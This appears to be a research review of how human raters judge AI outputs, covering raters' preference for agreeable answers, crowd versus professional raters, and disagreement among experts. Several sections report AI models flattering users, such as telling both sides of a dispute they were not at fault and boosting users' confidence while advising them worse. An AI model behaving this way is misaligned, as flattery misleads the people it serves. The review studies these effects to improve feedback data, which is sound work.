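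Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' preference for agreement depends on the kind of claim, the user and the instructions to raters. They reject the broader explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally like agreement, since the preference should then appear everywhere and persist when the user is wrong. On invalid moral claims, it nearly vanished in HH-RLHF and turned slightly negative in Community Alignment. They also used a stricter measure of whether an answer agreed when it should have corrected the user. Preferred answers scored only slightly worse than rejected ones in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and almost the same in Community Alignment.

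### How local the preference is

The figures support the paper's claim that the preference varies, but they give less support to its claim that the preference is concentrated where agreement is appropriate. The second claim holds for HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, however, the largest gap in the table is on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, where agreement is least appropriate. "Local" therefore describes the preference accurately, but anyone who trains a model on Arena votes about moral questions still has reason to worry about it.

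The Arena figure is also uncertain because it may come from a small sample. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported a gap for any kind of claim with more than 100 pairs. If there were only about 100 pairs, and the two answers were equally agreeable in about half of them, the margin of error would be roughly 13 points on either side of 23.4. That would be enough to show that voters favoured agreement, but not that they favoured it more than on valid factual claims. Several hundred pairs would make that contrast firmer.

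The table also has no row for valid moral claims, so we cannot tell whether Arena voters favour agreement more when the user is wrong or favour it on all moral questions. The +19.6 on contested moral claims makes the second possibility plausible. The table also lacks a row for invalid factual claims, which would be the natural comparison with Sharma's misconceptions.

Another difficulty is that a language model decided which moral claims were invalid. It matched the majority label in 92% of the 299 examples that the researchers labelled themselves. On the preference data, however, different grading models often disagreed. Kappa between pairs of graders ranged from 0.39 to 0.52 for whether an answer had agreed inappropriately, and from 0.29 to 0.41 for which of two answers was more agreeable. If these disagreements are random errors, they shrink the measured difference between preferred and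 rejected answers, and the real preference is stronger than the table suggests. If the graders lean towards a particular moral outlook, some of the votes for "invalid" claims may reflect an honest difference of opinion.

The finding that preferred answers were more agreeable on average is more secure than the ranking of the three collections. It held in every collection with each of three graders. With the main grader, the gap was larger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena, but with Claude 4.5 Sonnet it was 10.2 points in Arena and 7.1 in HH-RLHF.

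The stakes of the user's claim also affected the preference for agreement. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF. The real users in Chatbot Arena may want more support when a matter is important to them, while the crowd raters playing a user in HH-RLHF may become more careful when a mistake could do harm. The comparison can't confirm this, because the two collections also had different prompts, models and instructions.

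Raters also showed a somewhat stronger preference for validating answers when users had signalled that they did not want to hear disagreement. This looks like consideration for the user's wishes, and it suggests that kindness plays some part even in ratings of ordinary conversations.

### Advice about one's own behaviour

Kindness should matter most when a person asks whether they behaved badly, because there is often no fact to look up and a correction is also a criticism. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied such cases in three experiments with 2,405 people (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026).

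In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had decided that the person asking was at fault, but the participants did not know this. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or took the forum's side. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model over eight turns. Some of them used a model that was about as affirming as commercial systems, and the others used one that was not affirming.

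Participants rated the affirming replies as better, trusted the model behind them more and were more willing to use it again. The preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives quality ratings for two of the experiments. On a seven-point scale, affirming replies scored about 0.6 points higher in an imagined dispute and about 0.5 points higher in a real one, a 9% increase in each case.

Participants who got an affirming reply also judged themselves more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. This makes the quality ratings harder to interpret. Some participants may have rated the reply highly because they enjoyed the support, and others because it had convinced them they were right and so seemed accurate.

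A warm tone does not seem to explain the result. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the reply sounded friendly or machine-like. In another, they varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. After accounting for these differences, they found that participants still preferred replies that told them they had acted well.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system and then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic system got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging system more often praised its objectivity.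 This suggests that at least some people prefer agreement for how it feels, without mistaking it for better advice, and a rater who gives a single overall score can't record that distinction.

Flattery is hard to spot in a single conversation, even for a rater who wants to penalise it. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, gave 11 models both sides of 1,591 disputes, one side at a time, and asked whether the person writing was at fault. On average, the models told both sides that they were not at fault in 48% of disputes. A rater sees only one version of a dispute, and "you did nothing wrong" may be a reasonable reply to that version, so the flattery shows only when someone compares the two replies. The same researchers found that existing human preference datasets reward this kind of affirmation, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences as small.

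### More agreement than usual

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) made an agreeable chatbot more agreeable and found no improvement in its ratings among 1,510 American adults. This suggests that people don't always prefer more agreement.

Each participant made ten decisions out of a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger, or how much tax someone owed. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning. They then made a final choice, either straight away or after talking to an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The more sycophantic chatbot differed only in having an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. About 62% of the points the ordinary chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

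Participants rated each conversation for usefulness and enjoyment on five-point scales. They also said whether they would like the same chatbot again, knowing that the researchers would act on a few of these requests. The extra sycophancy lowered usefulness ratings by 0.07 points and enjoyment ratings by 0.03. It lowered the share of people who wanted the same chatbot again by 1.5 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance. Whether the chatbot ran on GPT-5.2 or the older GPT-4o made almost three times as much difference to usefulness ratings. Overall, people seemed nearly indifferent to the extra sycophancy.

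This need not contradict Cheng's result, because the two studies compared different things. Cheng's participants got a reply that supported them or one that did not, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a supportive chatbot with a very supportive one. When they sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) similarly reports that an assistant with no added instructions about its character agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time. Conlon and Schwardmann note that their result does not show that people dislike sycophancy as such. People may like agreement up to about the level that current models provide and gain nothing from more.

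The subjects of the conversations differed too. Most of the 30 decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's study involved real money, and some had a correct answer that earned a bonus, so a participant who was about to miscalculate a tax bill could profit from being told. Cheng's participants had nothing to gain from criticism, and it could make them think worse of themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann did include decisions with a moral side, such as how much to give away, but they acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects when identity or ego is involved.

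Another difference is that participants in the decision study talked to each kind of chatbot three or four times, so they had some basis for comparison, while Cheng's participants talked to only one kind. Someone who has recently had a more balanced conversation may be more likely to notice what an affirming reply leaves out than someone who has read only that reply.

Because the two studies differ in all these ways at once, they can't show which difference matters most. An experiment could settle this by testing three levels of agreement (opposed, ordinary and extra) in both personal conflicts and practical decisions. If ratings rose from opposed to ordinary and then levelled off for both subjects, the two studies' results would fit on one curve. If extra agreement kept raising ratings only in personal conflicts, the subject would be the more important difference.

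In the decision study, the more sycophantic chatbot made people more confident in their choices than the ordinary one did, but it seemed to help them less in getting the right answer. The difference in errors was not always statistically significant. If users had rated the chatbots only by how confident they felt after a conversation, the more sycophantic one would have scored higher, even though it seemed to be the worse adviser.

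### When the rater wrote the prompt

In their analysis of training on biased choices, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. There are good reasons to expect this, since all three causes of rater sycophancy can apply to a user who states a mistaken belief and then rates the answers. That user shares the mistake, may be hurt by a correction, and may know too little about the subject to judge an argument.

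The evidence is suggestive but mixed. As the conjecture predicts, Arena voters, who write their own prompts, showed by far the strongest preference for agreement on invalid moral claims. But Arena differs from the other collections in its models, prompts, instructions and raters, and any of these could produce the gap.

Cheng's experiments weakly suggest the opposite. Affirmation raised quality ratings about as much when people imagined that someone else's dispute was their own as when they discussed a real dispute of their own. Imagining oneself as the user may therefore be enough to create the preference. This comparison is also imperfect. A crowd had found the user at fault in the imagined disputes, while the real ones were deliberately ambiguous, so an affirming reply was less likely to be wrong in the real ones.

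In the decision study, the chatbot supported a leaning that participants themselves held, and they could edit the message that described it. They still did not reward the extra support. Having their own view at stake is evidently not enough to make people reward agreement, at least when the chatbot is already agreeable and they gain from making a good decision.

A direct test would keep everything constant except the rater. Researchers would ask people to write prompts that include something they believe, and obtain reference labels for those beliefs. For each prompt, they would produce one answer that agrees with the belief and one that disagrees, matched for length, detail and tone. The person who wrote the prompt and several strangers would then each choose between the two answers. All of them would see the same text and have the same instructions and internet access.

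The important cases are those in which the author is wrong. If the conjecture is right, authors will prefer the agreeing answer more often than strangers do, and the gap should be larger on invalid claims than on valid ones, where both groups ought to prefer agreement anyway. Beliefs about the author's private life would be unsuitable for the main comparison because the author knows things about it that a stranger does not. A difference in ratings could then reflect better information rather than bias.

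The test could also help separate the causes. Before seeing the answers, each stranger would say whether they held the mistaken belief. If strangers who share the mistake choose like the prompt's author, the shared mistake explains the bias. If authors still favour agreement more than those strangers do, something about being the user contributes to the bias, and kindness to oneself is the obvious candidate. Researchers could ask a third group to imagine that they had written the prompt, which would show how well crowd raters playing the user can substitute for real users.

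Such a study need not be very large. If the answers differed in agreeableness about as often as they do in Chatbot Arena, roughly 750 independent votes from each group on invalid claims would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in the gap. It would be harder to find enough people who are sincerely wrong about something researchers can check and who do not realise that this is why they were invited.

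## What professional raters catch that crowd raters miss

Someone who knows a subject can judge an answer by more than its tone, so professional raters should be harder to mislead than crowd raters. Researchers have tested this directly by having both groups rate the same translations, fiction and labels for political texts. The better-qualified raters usually noticed more, but there were exceptions. Professionals also often differ from crowd raters in pay, practice and instructions, as well as in knowledge.

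### Translation

Crowd raters can judge a machine translation well enough when its faults are obvious. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) warns that the studies supporting the use of crowd raters tested older systems, and that the findings may not hold for better ones. The warning matters because Hassan and colleagues had used ratings from bilingual crowd raters to claim in 2018 that their Chinese-to-English system was as good as professional translators.

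In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google compared professional and crowd raters. They used news texts from the 2020 round of WMT, a yearly machine translation competition. The texts came to 1,418 segments for English to German and 2,000 for Chinese to English, with ten translations of each. Two or three of the ten were by people and the rest by machine systems.

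Crowd raters scored each translated segment from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar). Six professional translators used the same scale, while six others highlighted up to five errors in each segment and graded them. A major error counted for 5 points, a minor one for 1 point and a small punctuation error for 0.1. A completely garbled segment got 25 points, the worst possible score.

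| Translation | Crowd score (0–6) | Professional score (0–6) | Professional error points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English to German** | | | |
| Human B | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human P (paraphrase) | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku, best machine | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Online-A, worst machine | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| **Chinese to English** | | | |
| Human A | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
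| Human B | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans, best machine | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |
| THUNLP, the crowd's favourite | 5.11 | 3.98 | 5.34 |
| Online-B, worst machine | 4.83 | 3.89 | 5.85 |

The crowd gave almost everything a score of about 5. For German, its average scores spanned 0.46 points, compared with 1.84 for the professionals. Raters who clicked at random would have pulled the averages towards the middle of the scale, so the crowd seems to have been lenient, either because it did not see the errors or did not look for them. This fits the finding by Castilho and colleagues (2017) that crowd raters accept subtle translation errors more readily than professionals do.

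A lenient crowd can still rank translations in the right order. Ten translations make 45 pairs, and for German the crowd's average scores put 41 of them in the same order as the professionals' error points. For Chinese to English, the two orders matched on only 27 pairs, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from random ordering.

The crowd may have done so much worse with Chinese because the machines' English read almost as well as the people's, so a rater who mainly noticed fluency would have seen little difference between them. In the error marks for the English translations of Chinese texts, machines lost 1.5 times as many points as people for inaccuracy but only 1.1 times as many for poor fluency. In the German translations, they lost 3.3 times as many for inaccuracy and 2.1 times as many for poor fluency.

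The crowd also undervalued a translation that was correct but freely worded. For one German version, linguists had reworded an existing human translation as much as they could. Professionals ranked this paraphrase third, ahead of every machine translation, while the crowd ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues say this supports the view that crowds prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate.

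The paper's main finding is that the professionals' ranking differed sharply from WMT's official one, but that comparison is not purely between professionals and crowds. For Chinese, WMT's crowd raters compared each translation with a human translation instead of the Chinese original. For German, WMT used a mix of researchers and translators, and their ranking matched the professionals' error points on only 29 of the 45 pairs of systems. Freitag's own crowd did better than that, despite having less background. WMT's design was weaker, with an average of 0.47 usable ratings per segment and different documents rated for different systems.

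About 62% of the points the professionals took off the German machine translations, and 70% for Chinese to English, were for inaccuracy, which is less a matter of taste than style is. Both groups of professionals also ranked every human translation above every machine one. This suggests that they were better at finding errors, although they could in principle just have shared a taste, since these translations had no reference labels.

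### Fiction

Raters have no original to check a story against, and researchers running early tests of machine-written stories had trouble getting raters to pay attention. *COMPASS* (2022) describes a 2019 study in which Ippolito and colleagues hid one check question among 11. Average Mechanical Turk workers did little better on it than random guessing.

Karpinska and colleagues (2021) compared Mechanical Turk workers with English teachers. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites their study as a case where experts were needed to tell human writing from machine writing. It also cites Clark and colleagues, who found that Mechanical Turk workers tend to judge a text by its form rather than its content. The survey reports that crowd workers are suitable for evaluating some aspects of quality, but struggle to judge whether a text is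 useful or repeats itself.

Language models write much better now than they did then, and the newer evidence is less one-sided. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had writers from leading American creative writing programmes compete with models. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. The judges were 28 of these writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated crowd raters from Prolific. They read one human and one AI passage, unlabelled, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

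In the first condition, the researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro a prompt with instructions and a few examples. In the second, they fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on the complete works of one author at a time.

| Share of choices that went to the AI passage | Trained writers | Crowd raters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted, better written | 27% | 57% |
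| Fine-tuned, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned, better written | 58% | 70% |

The shares for prompted models were calculated from the published odds ratios, because odds ratios can make preferences look larger than they are. For example, the trained writers' odds ratio of 8.16 for style after fine-tuning means that they chose the AI passage about three times as often as the human one. The ratio is this large because it divides the AI passage's odds of winning (0.74 to 0.26) by the human passage's odds (0.26 to 0.74).

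With prompted models, trained writers and crowd raters reached opposite verdicts on which passage was better written. The trained writers agreed with one another far more on that question, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08 for the crowd. The crowd raters still leaned towards the AI passages overall, so their votes were not pure noise. The higher agreement shows that the trained writers applied something closer to a common standard, but it cannot show that they were right, because literary quality has no reference label.

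Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' verdict, which gives a clue to what they had disliked. An AI-text detector called Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the prompted condition, trained writers were much less likely to choose passages with high detector scores, while crowd raters were no less likely to choose them. This is limited evidence of what the writers disliked, because the score mostly showed whether a human or an AI had written the text. The detector flagged nearly every prompted passage and no human one.

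Before fine-tuning, measurable features of style, especially the density of clichés, accounted for 16.4% of the link between detector scores and the trained writers' choices. After fine-tuning, they accounted for 1.3%, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The trained writers were therefore reacting partly to clichés, but most of the link remains unexplained.

The trained writers may have disliked other faults of machine prose that the researchers did not measure, or they may have recognised the prose as a machine's and marked it down for that reason. Fine-tuning would change their verdict in either case, because it removed both the faults and the signs of machine authorship. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking trained writers to judge clichéd passages written by people and to guess who wrote each one.

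Whatever cue the trained writers used, their verdict depended on how the developer had trained the model. When the model changed, the gap between the groups on writing quality shrank from about 31 percentage points to 12. Professionals who are good at spotting the typical faults of today's models may have less of an advantage with the next ones.

### Labels for political texts

Written rules leave less room for taste than a question about good prose does, so they might help crowd raters. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested this with one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science studies. One task was to decide whether a passage presented climate change as a security threat. The three authors, doctoral students with training in political science, each labelled the texts independently, using the same written rules as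 13 language models and 165 crowd raters. Each crowd rater did one task of 20 texts, half of which the researchers had chosen because models disagreed about them.

Crowd raters agreed with the three coders less than the models did, with an average alpha of 0.199 compared with 0.329. The 95% confidence interval for the gap was 0.033 to 0.226, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. In three of the 14 tasks, however, crowd raters agreed with the coders more than the models did. When the question was whether a text described Western dysfunction, their alpha was 0.432, compared with 0.215 for the models.

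The comparison probably overstates how much specialist knowledge helped. The coders knew the written rules better than any crowd rater could because they had prepared them, although they had not trained for the tasks or discussed difficult cases. They also had help from GPT-5.5 in drafting the rules, which may have led to wording that suits language models.

Agreement with the coders is not the same as accuracy either. Nakamura and colleagues argue that much disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and crowd raters did disagree most about the texts that divided the coders. But ambiguity cannot explain the whole gap, because the models were given the same ambiguous material and still came closer to the coders' judgements than the crowd raters did.

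Crowd raters also agreed poorly when they judged AI answers against a detailed list of faults. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues had 468 Prolific workers assess 900 answers, with about five ratings per answer. The questions included whether the assistant had corrected a user's misinformation and whether it had asked for missing details. The raters had to explain the problems they found, and they worked from materials much like those given to an AI judge, which deducted points for listed faults.

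The alpha between one rater and the mean of the others was 0.320, while OpenAI's o3 model reached 0.583 with the mean of all the raters. This comparison slightly favours o3, because the mean of all the raters is a little steadier than the mean of all but one.

When Sturgeon and colleagues reviewed cases where o3 and the crowd disagreed, they tended to side with o3. They suggest that the crowd raters may have lacked knowledge or spent too little time. Their siding with o3 is weak evidence, since o3 was applying a list of faults that they had written. The 0.320 shows that one crowd rater's score is a poor guide even to what other crowd raters think. It does not measure what a professional would have caught, because no professional raters took part.

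### Raters who say they are experts

Work platforms let researchers select people who report a relevant skill. This costs less than hiring professionals, but it works only if the reports reflect real skill. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) tested this approach on a grammar task. Raters read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" referred to a group, to any person of a certain kind, or to one particular person. Hartmann supplied the reference labels, and a colleague with expertise in linguistics agreed with them closely (kappa 0.83).

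The 41 crowd raters who listed "English language" among their skills got 68.5% right, and the 25 who did not list it got 69.0%. Seven local students with good results in linguistics classes got 80.8%, even though the crowd raters were native English speakers and English was a second language for all or nearly all of the students.

Hartmann suspects that people on Prolific did not take "English language" to mean linguistics. If so, the filter may have failed because the label was vague, and a clearer question might select better raters. The result still fits the Steyvers study, where self-rated knowledge did not detectably help people judge answers.

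The students' lead over the crowd is less certain than the failure of the filter, because with only seven students the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). One student got 95.7%, the best score of any person or model in the study, and the other six averaged about 78%. Two of the students had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which probably helped them with newer uses of "they".

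Some crowd raters did very well, and the best reached 89.6%. Hartmann also dropped raters who did worse than chance on comments that required looking up the surrounding discussion, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. The remaining 20, including 18 crowd raters, averaged 78.5%. Choosing raters by accuracy guarantees some improvement on the same test, so a fair estimate would need new comments. But the result suggests that testing raters is a better way to find good ones than asking them about their skills.

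### Where a crowd is good enough

Snow and colleagues showed in 2008 that the pooled labels of a few non-experts could match an expert's on simple language tasks. These tasks mostly require knowledge that any fluent speaker has, so non-experts err mainly through carelessness, which pooling can correct.

Hartmann's more recent study pooled answers from 48 people, only seven of them students and the rest self-described experts. The pool's most common answer was right 86.2% of the time, which is better than the students' own average.

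Freitag's German results are consistent with this. The crowd misjudged how large the differences between translations were, but its averages over more than a thousand segments ranked most of the systems correctly. Averaging worked much less well for Chinese to English, where the machines' fluent English gave raters little reason to suspect a mistranslation. A crowd is therefore a reasonable choice when most of its members can spot the errors.

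### Expertise and what comes with it

Professional raters often work under better conditions than crowds, which may explain some of their advantage. In Freitag's study, the rating scale cannot explain the difference, because the crowd used the same scale as the professionals who gave single scores. The professionals also ordered the systems in almost the same way whether they gave single scores or marked errors. The two methods agreed on 44 of the 45 pairs of systems for German and never contradicted each other for Chinese to English, although the single scores produced one tie.

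Marking errors is more useful for judging individual segments, where the two professional methods agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. Freitag and colleagues also argue that error marks separate systems of similar quality better than scores do. Their example is a pair of Chinese-to-English systems that differed by only 0.04 on the 0–6 scale and by more in error points. But the two measures use different units. As a share of the range between the best and worst machines, the gap was about 29% by score and about 35% by error points, so the gain in this example is small.

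Giving crowd raters a list of errors does not make them judge as professionals do. Hosking's crowd raters had such a list and still missed most of the factual errors, and Sturgeon's raters agreed poorly even though they worked from a list of faults.

Clearer instructions help crowd raters agree with one another, but their effect on accuracy is less certain. Nakamura and colleagues randomly assigned crowd raters to use either the original or an improved set of rules for the same 20 texts. The improved rules raised agreement among the raters from an alpha of 0.05 to 0.36. Crowd raters matched the three coders 60.3% of the time with the original rules and 65.8% with the improved ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. With 22 raters in total, the test could easily have missed a real improvement of that size.

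Poor instructions can also make good raters look wrong. Hartmann's rules classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but another part implied they were generic. Many raters marked them as generic. Accepting those answers raised the 20 selected raters' average score from 78.5% to 79.7%, so this flaw explains little of their error rate.

The typical crowd rater in Nakamura's study finished the whole survey, including its 20 texts, in 12.8 minutes, and those who took longer did not agree more with the coders. But nobody was assigned extra time, and a slow rater may have been distracted rather than careful. The apparent advantage of crowd raters who followed the news more or had more education disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between the tasks.

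The studies provide little evidence about the effect of pay. Hartmann paid the local students 30 Swiss francs for about an hour's work and the Prolific raters £15 an hour, which is high for the platform. The students earned more, but they also differed in training and recruitment, and may have taken more care over a task from their own university. Testing the effect of pay would require randomly assigning different rates to people with the same qualifications.

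In the translation study, practice is a stronger alternative to expertise as an explanation for the professionals' advantage. Each German professional who marked errors rated about 7,000 segments, while the average crowd rater for the same language pair scored about 51. Someone who sees many versions of the same sentences learns which mistakes to expect and can apply a more consistent standard. The professionals also gave three ratings per segment, compared with one from the crowd.

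Lack of practice alone seems unlikely to explain why the crowd failed on Chinese to English, since those raters averaged nearly 300 segments each and still did worse than the German crowd. The comparison is rough because the languages and systems also differed. A better test would give crowd raters thousands of practice segments with corrections and measure how far they catch up with translators.

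None of these comparisons varied how confident a text sounded or whether it agreed with a user. Translators can recognise a fluent mistranslation because they know both languages, and physicians' medical knowledge probably helps them recognise a confident but false diagnosis in the same way.

### Crowd raters who use AI

A crowd rater can also paste the task into a chatbot and copy its answer. The chatbot's judgement is then recorded as a human rating. This matters most when developers use the ratings to train a new model, because the model learns the chatbot's preferences instead of people's.

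To deter raters from using AI, Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting in their survey, added a text field that only automated programs could see, and used bot detection and attention checks. These measures make AI use harder, but a determined rater can still photograph the screen or retype the text. We also can't tell from these measures how many people would have used AI without them.

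The ratings give some evidence that most crowd raters did not copy their answers from AI models. If most of Nakamura's crowd raters had copied from a recent model, they should have agreed with the coders about as well as the models did, but they agreed much less. In Hartmann's study, the best models got more than 90% right, compared with 69% for the crowd. The four AI judges that Sturgeon and colleagues compared agreed with one another at alphas between 0.72 and 0.80, so a crowd that mostly relied on such models would probably have agreed at well above 0.32.

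These figures make it unlikely that many raters in the three studies used strong models, but a minority could still have used AI, or a larger number could have used weak models. All three studies included checks for inattention, so the figures may not apply to commercial rating work with looser controls. Professional raters can use AI too, especially when they work remotely and are paid by the item.

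As models improve, it will be harder to see that raters are copying from them. As more raters copy from a good model, they will agree with each other and match reference labels more often, which would normally suggest that they had improved. Their remaining mistakes would be the model's own, which are the errors that human ratings are most needed to find.

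## Where professional raters fail

Professional raters often disagree. When two raters give opposite verdicts on a question with one right answer, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree. It can be much higher, because they may also agree on a wrong verdict.

Professional raters sometimes disagree because one of them made a mistake, had too little time, or was working outside their field. More time or a better-matched rater could remove many of these disagreements. But competent people can also disagree about what makes an answer good, and more checking won't settle that.

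### How often professionals agree

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on office work from 44 occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets and slide decks. People who worked in the occupation compared unlabelled deliverables, some made by a model and some by a professional. They spent over an hour on each comparison and agreed with one another 71% of the time. If every comparison had one right answer, these raters would have been wrong at least 14.5% of the time on average.

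When graders disagreed, the researchers did not try to settle on one verdict. Each model produced three deliverables for each of 220 tasks, and three people graded each deliverable. All nine verdicts on a task counted toward the model's win rate, so a split counted partly for the model and partly for the human professional. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The five-point gap between that rate and the rate at which experts agreed with each other looks small partly because the experts agreed so little.

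In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, physicians decide whether a model's answer meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer judged on one criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. They said "met" 77% of the time, so two physicians giving random verdicts at that rate would have disagreed on about 35% of cases. By this rough calculation, kappa is a little under 0.4.

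Borgohain and Mariathas also cite an agreement range of 55% to 75% from HealthBench's original report, which seems too low for a split rate of 22.5%. The range probably comes from a measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 on such a measure, depending on the theme, and random verdicts would score about 0.5.

HealthBench also left disagreements between physicians unresolved. A majority vote would seldom have settled them, since 94% of cases had exactly two graders. HealthBench kept every physician's verdict and found that an automated grader agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

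### Correctness and importance in scientific reviews

Kim and colleagues recruited scientists to judge reviews of papers in *Nature* journals. A second scientist independently judged the reviews of 27 of the 82 papers. The scientists agreed on correctness more often than the raters in GDPval or HealthBench agreed on their questions.

| What the scientists judged | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
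| **Criticisms written by people** | | | |
| Is it correct? | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| How much does it matter? | 60.2% | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Is there enough evidence? | 83.9% | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| **Criticisms written by AI** | | | |
| Is it correct? | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| How much does it matter? | 59.3% | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Is there enough evidence? | 94.3% | 0.29 | 0.94 |

Pairs of scientists agreed 84.7% of the time on whether a human-written criticism was correct, but the low kappa means that they rarely agreed on which criticisms were wrong. If both scientists in a pair rejected criticisms equally often, these figures imply that both rejected about 11 of the 568 criticisms and they disagreed on about 87. That means that when one scientist rejected a criticism, the other also rejected it only about a fifth of the time.

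On AI-written criticisms, the same calculation gives about 25 joint rejections and 42 splits out of 340, so when one scientist rejected a criticism, the other agreed more than half the time. The low kappa for human-written criticisms therefore doesn't reflect a general inability to spot errors. The AI reviewers' errors may have been easier to spot. In 37 comments, scientists pointed out that an AI reviewer had called something missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air-quality paper had not corrected a known bias, and the scientist replied with the line numbers of the correction.

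Some of the disagreements may also come from the instructions. Scientists had to reject a criticism if they had even slight doubt about it, and an unclear criticism counted as incorrect. Two scientists could therefore agree on the facts but give different verdicts because one was stricter. Kim and colleagues held no training session to align the scientists' standards, and they included both verdicts in the results when two scientists disagreed.

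Scientists agreed on how much a human-written criticism mattered only 60.2% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was higher than it was for correctness. They spread their answers more evenly over the three grades of importance, so they would have agreed less often by chance. They evidently shared some idea of what is important, but one scientist's grade is a poor guide to another's, and a difference between them doesn't show that either was wrong.

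### Mistakes and missing time

A rater who contradicts their own earlier verdict has probably made a mistake, since both verdicts come from the same training and values. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues (2017) in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. The pathologists agreed with their own earlier diagnosis for only 53% of biopsies with atypia, meaning cells that look abnormal but are not clearly cancerous. An earlier study by Elmore and colleagues found that pathologists' concordance on such cases was 48%. Much of the apparent disagreement between pathologists may therefore come from individual pathologists being inconsistent.

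HealthBench's physicians judged each case only once, so it is unknown how often they would have contradicted themselves. But a few bad raters do not explain why the physicians disagreed with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and that removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

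The criterion accounted for another 15.8% of the variation. The remaining 81.8% includes both disagreement over particular cases and differences between good and bad answers on which both physicians agreed. Borgohain and Mariathas treat all of it as disagreement, which overstates how much the physicians disagreed. A rough calculation from the split rate suggests that the differences they agreed on make up over a quarter of the remainder.

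The *Nature* reviews contain more direct evidence of professional error. The journals had picked all of these reviewers for their expertise, but on the average paper, Kim's scientists judged about 8% of the best human reviewer's criticisms to be incorrect or unclear, and about 21% of the worst reviewer's. The same scientists decided which reviewers were best and worst, which accounts for some of the gap.

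Reviewers of the same paper also tended to notice different things. Only about a quarter of one reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in another's review, perhaps because the reviewers had different specialities or too little time. Either way, if one professional does not mention a fault, that is weak evidence that there is none.

One of Kim's scientists said that they did not regularly check papers' computer code because it took too long. They were impressed when GPT-5.2 compared a paper's equations with its code and found an inconsistency that no other reviewer had raised. The GDPval graders spent over an hour on each comparison, but the tasks took professionals seven hours on average and came with up to 17 reference files. A grader with that much material would have to take some of the calculations on trust.

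### Work outside one's own field

Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less when they judged cases in their own specialty. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded, and the pattern was often unclear. They acknowledged that the test could easily have missed a real effect. The test also measured disagreement rather than accuracy.

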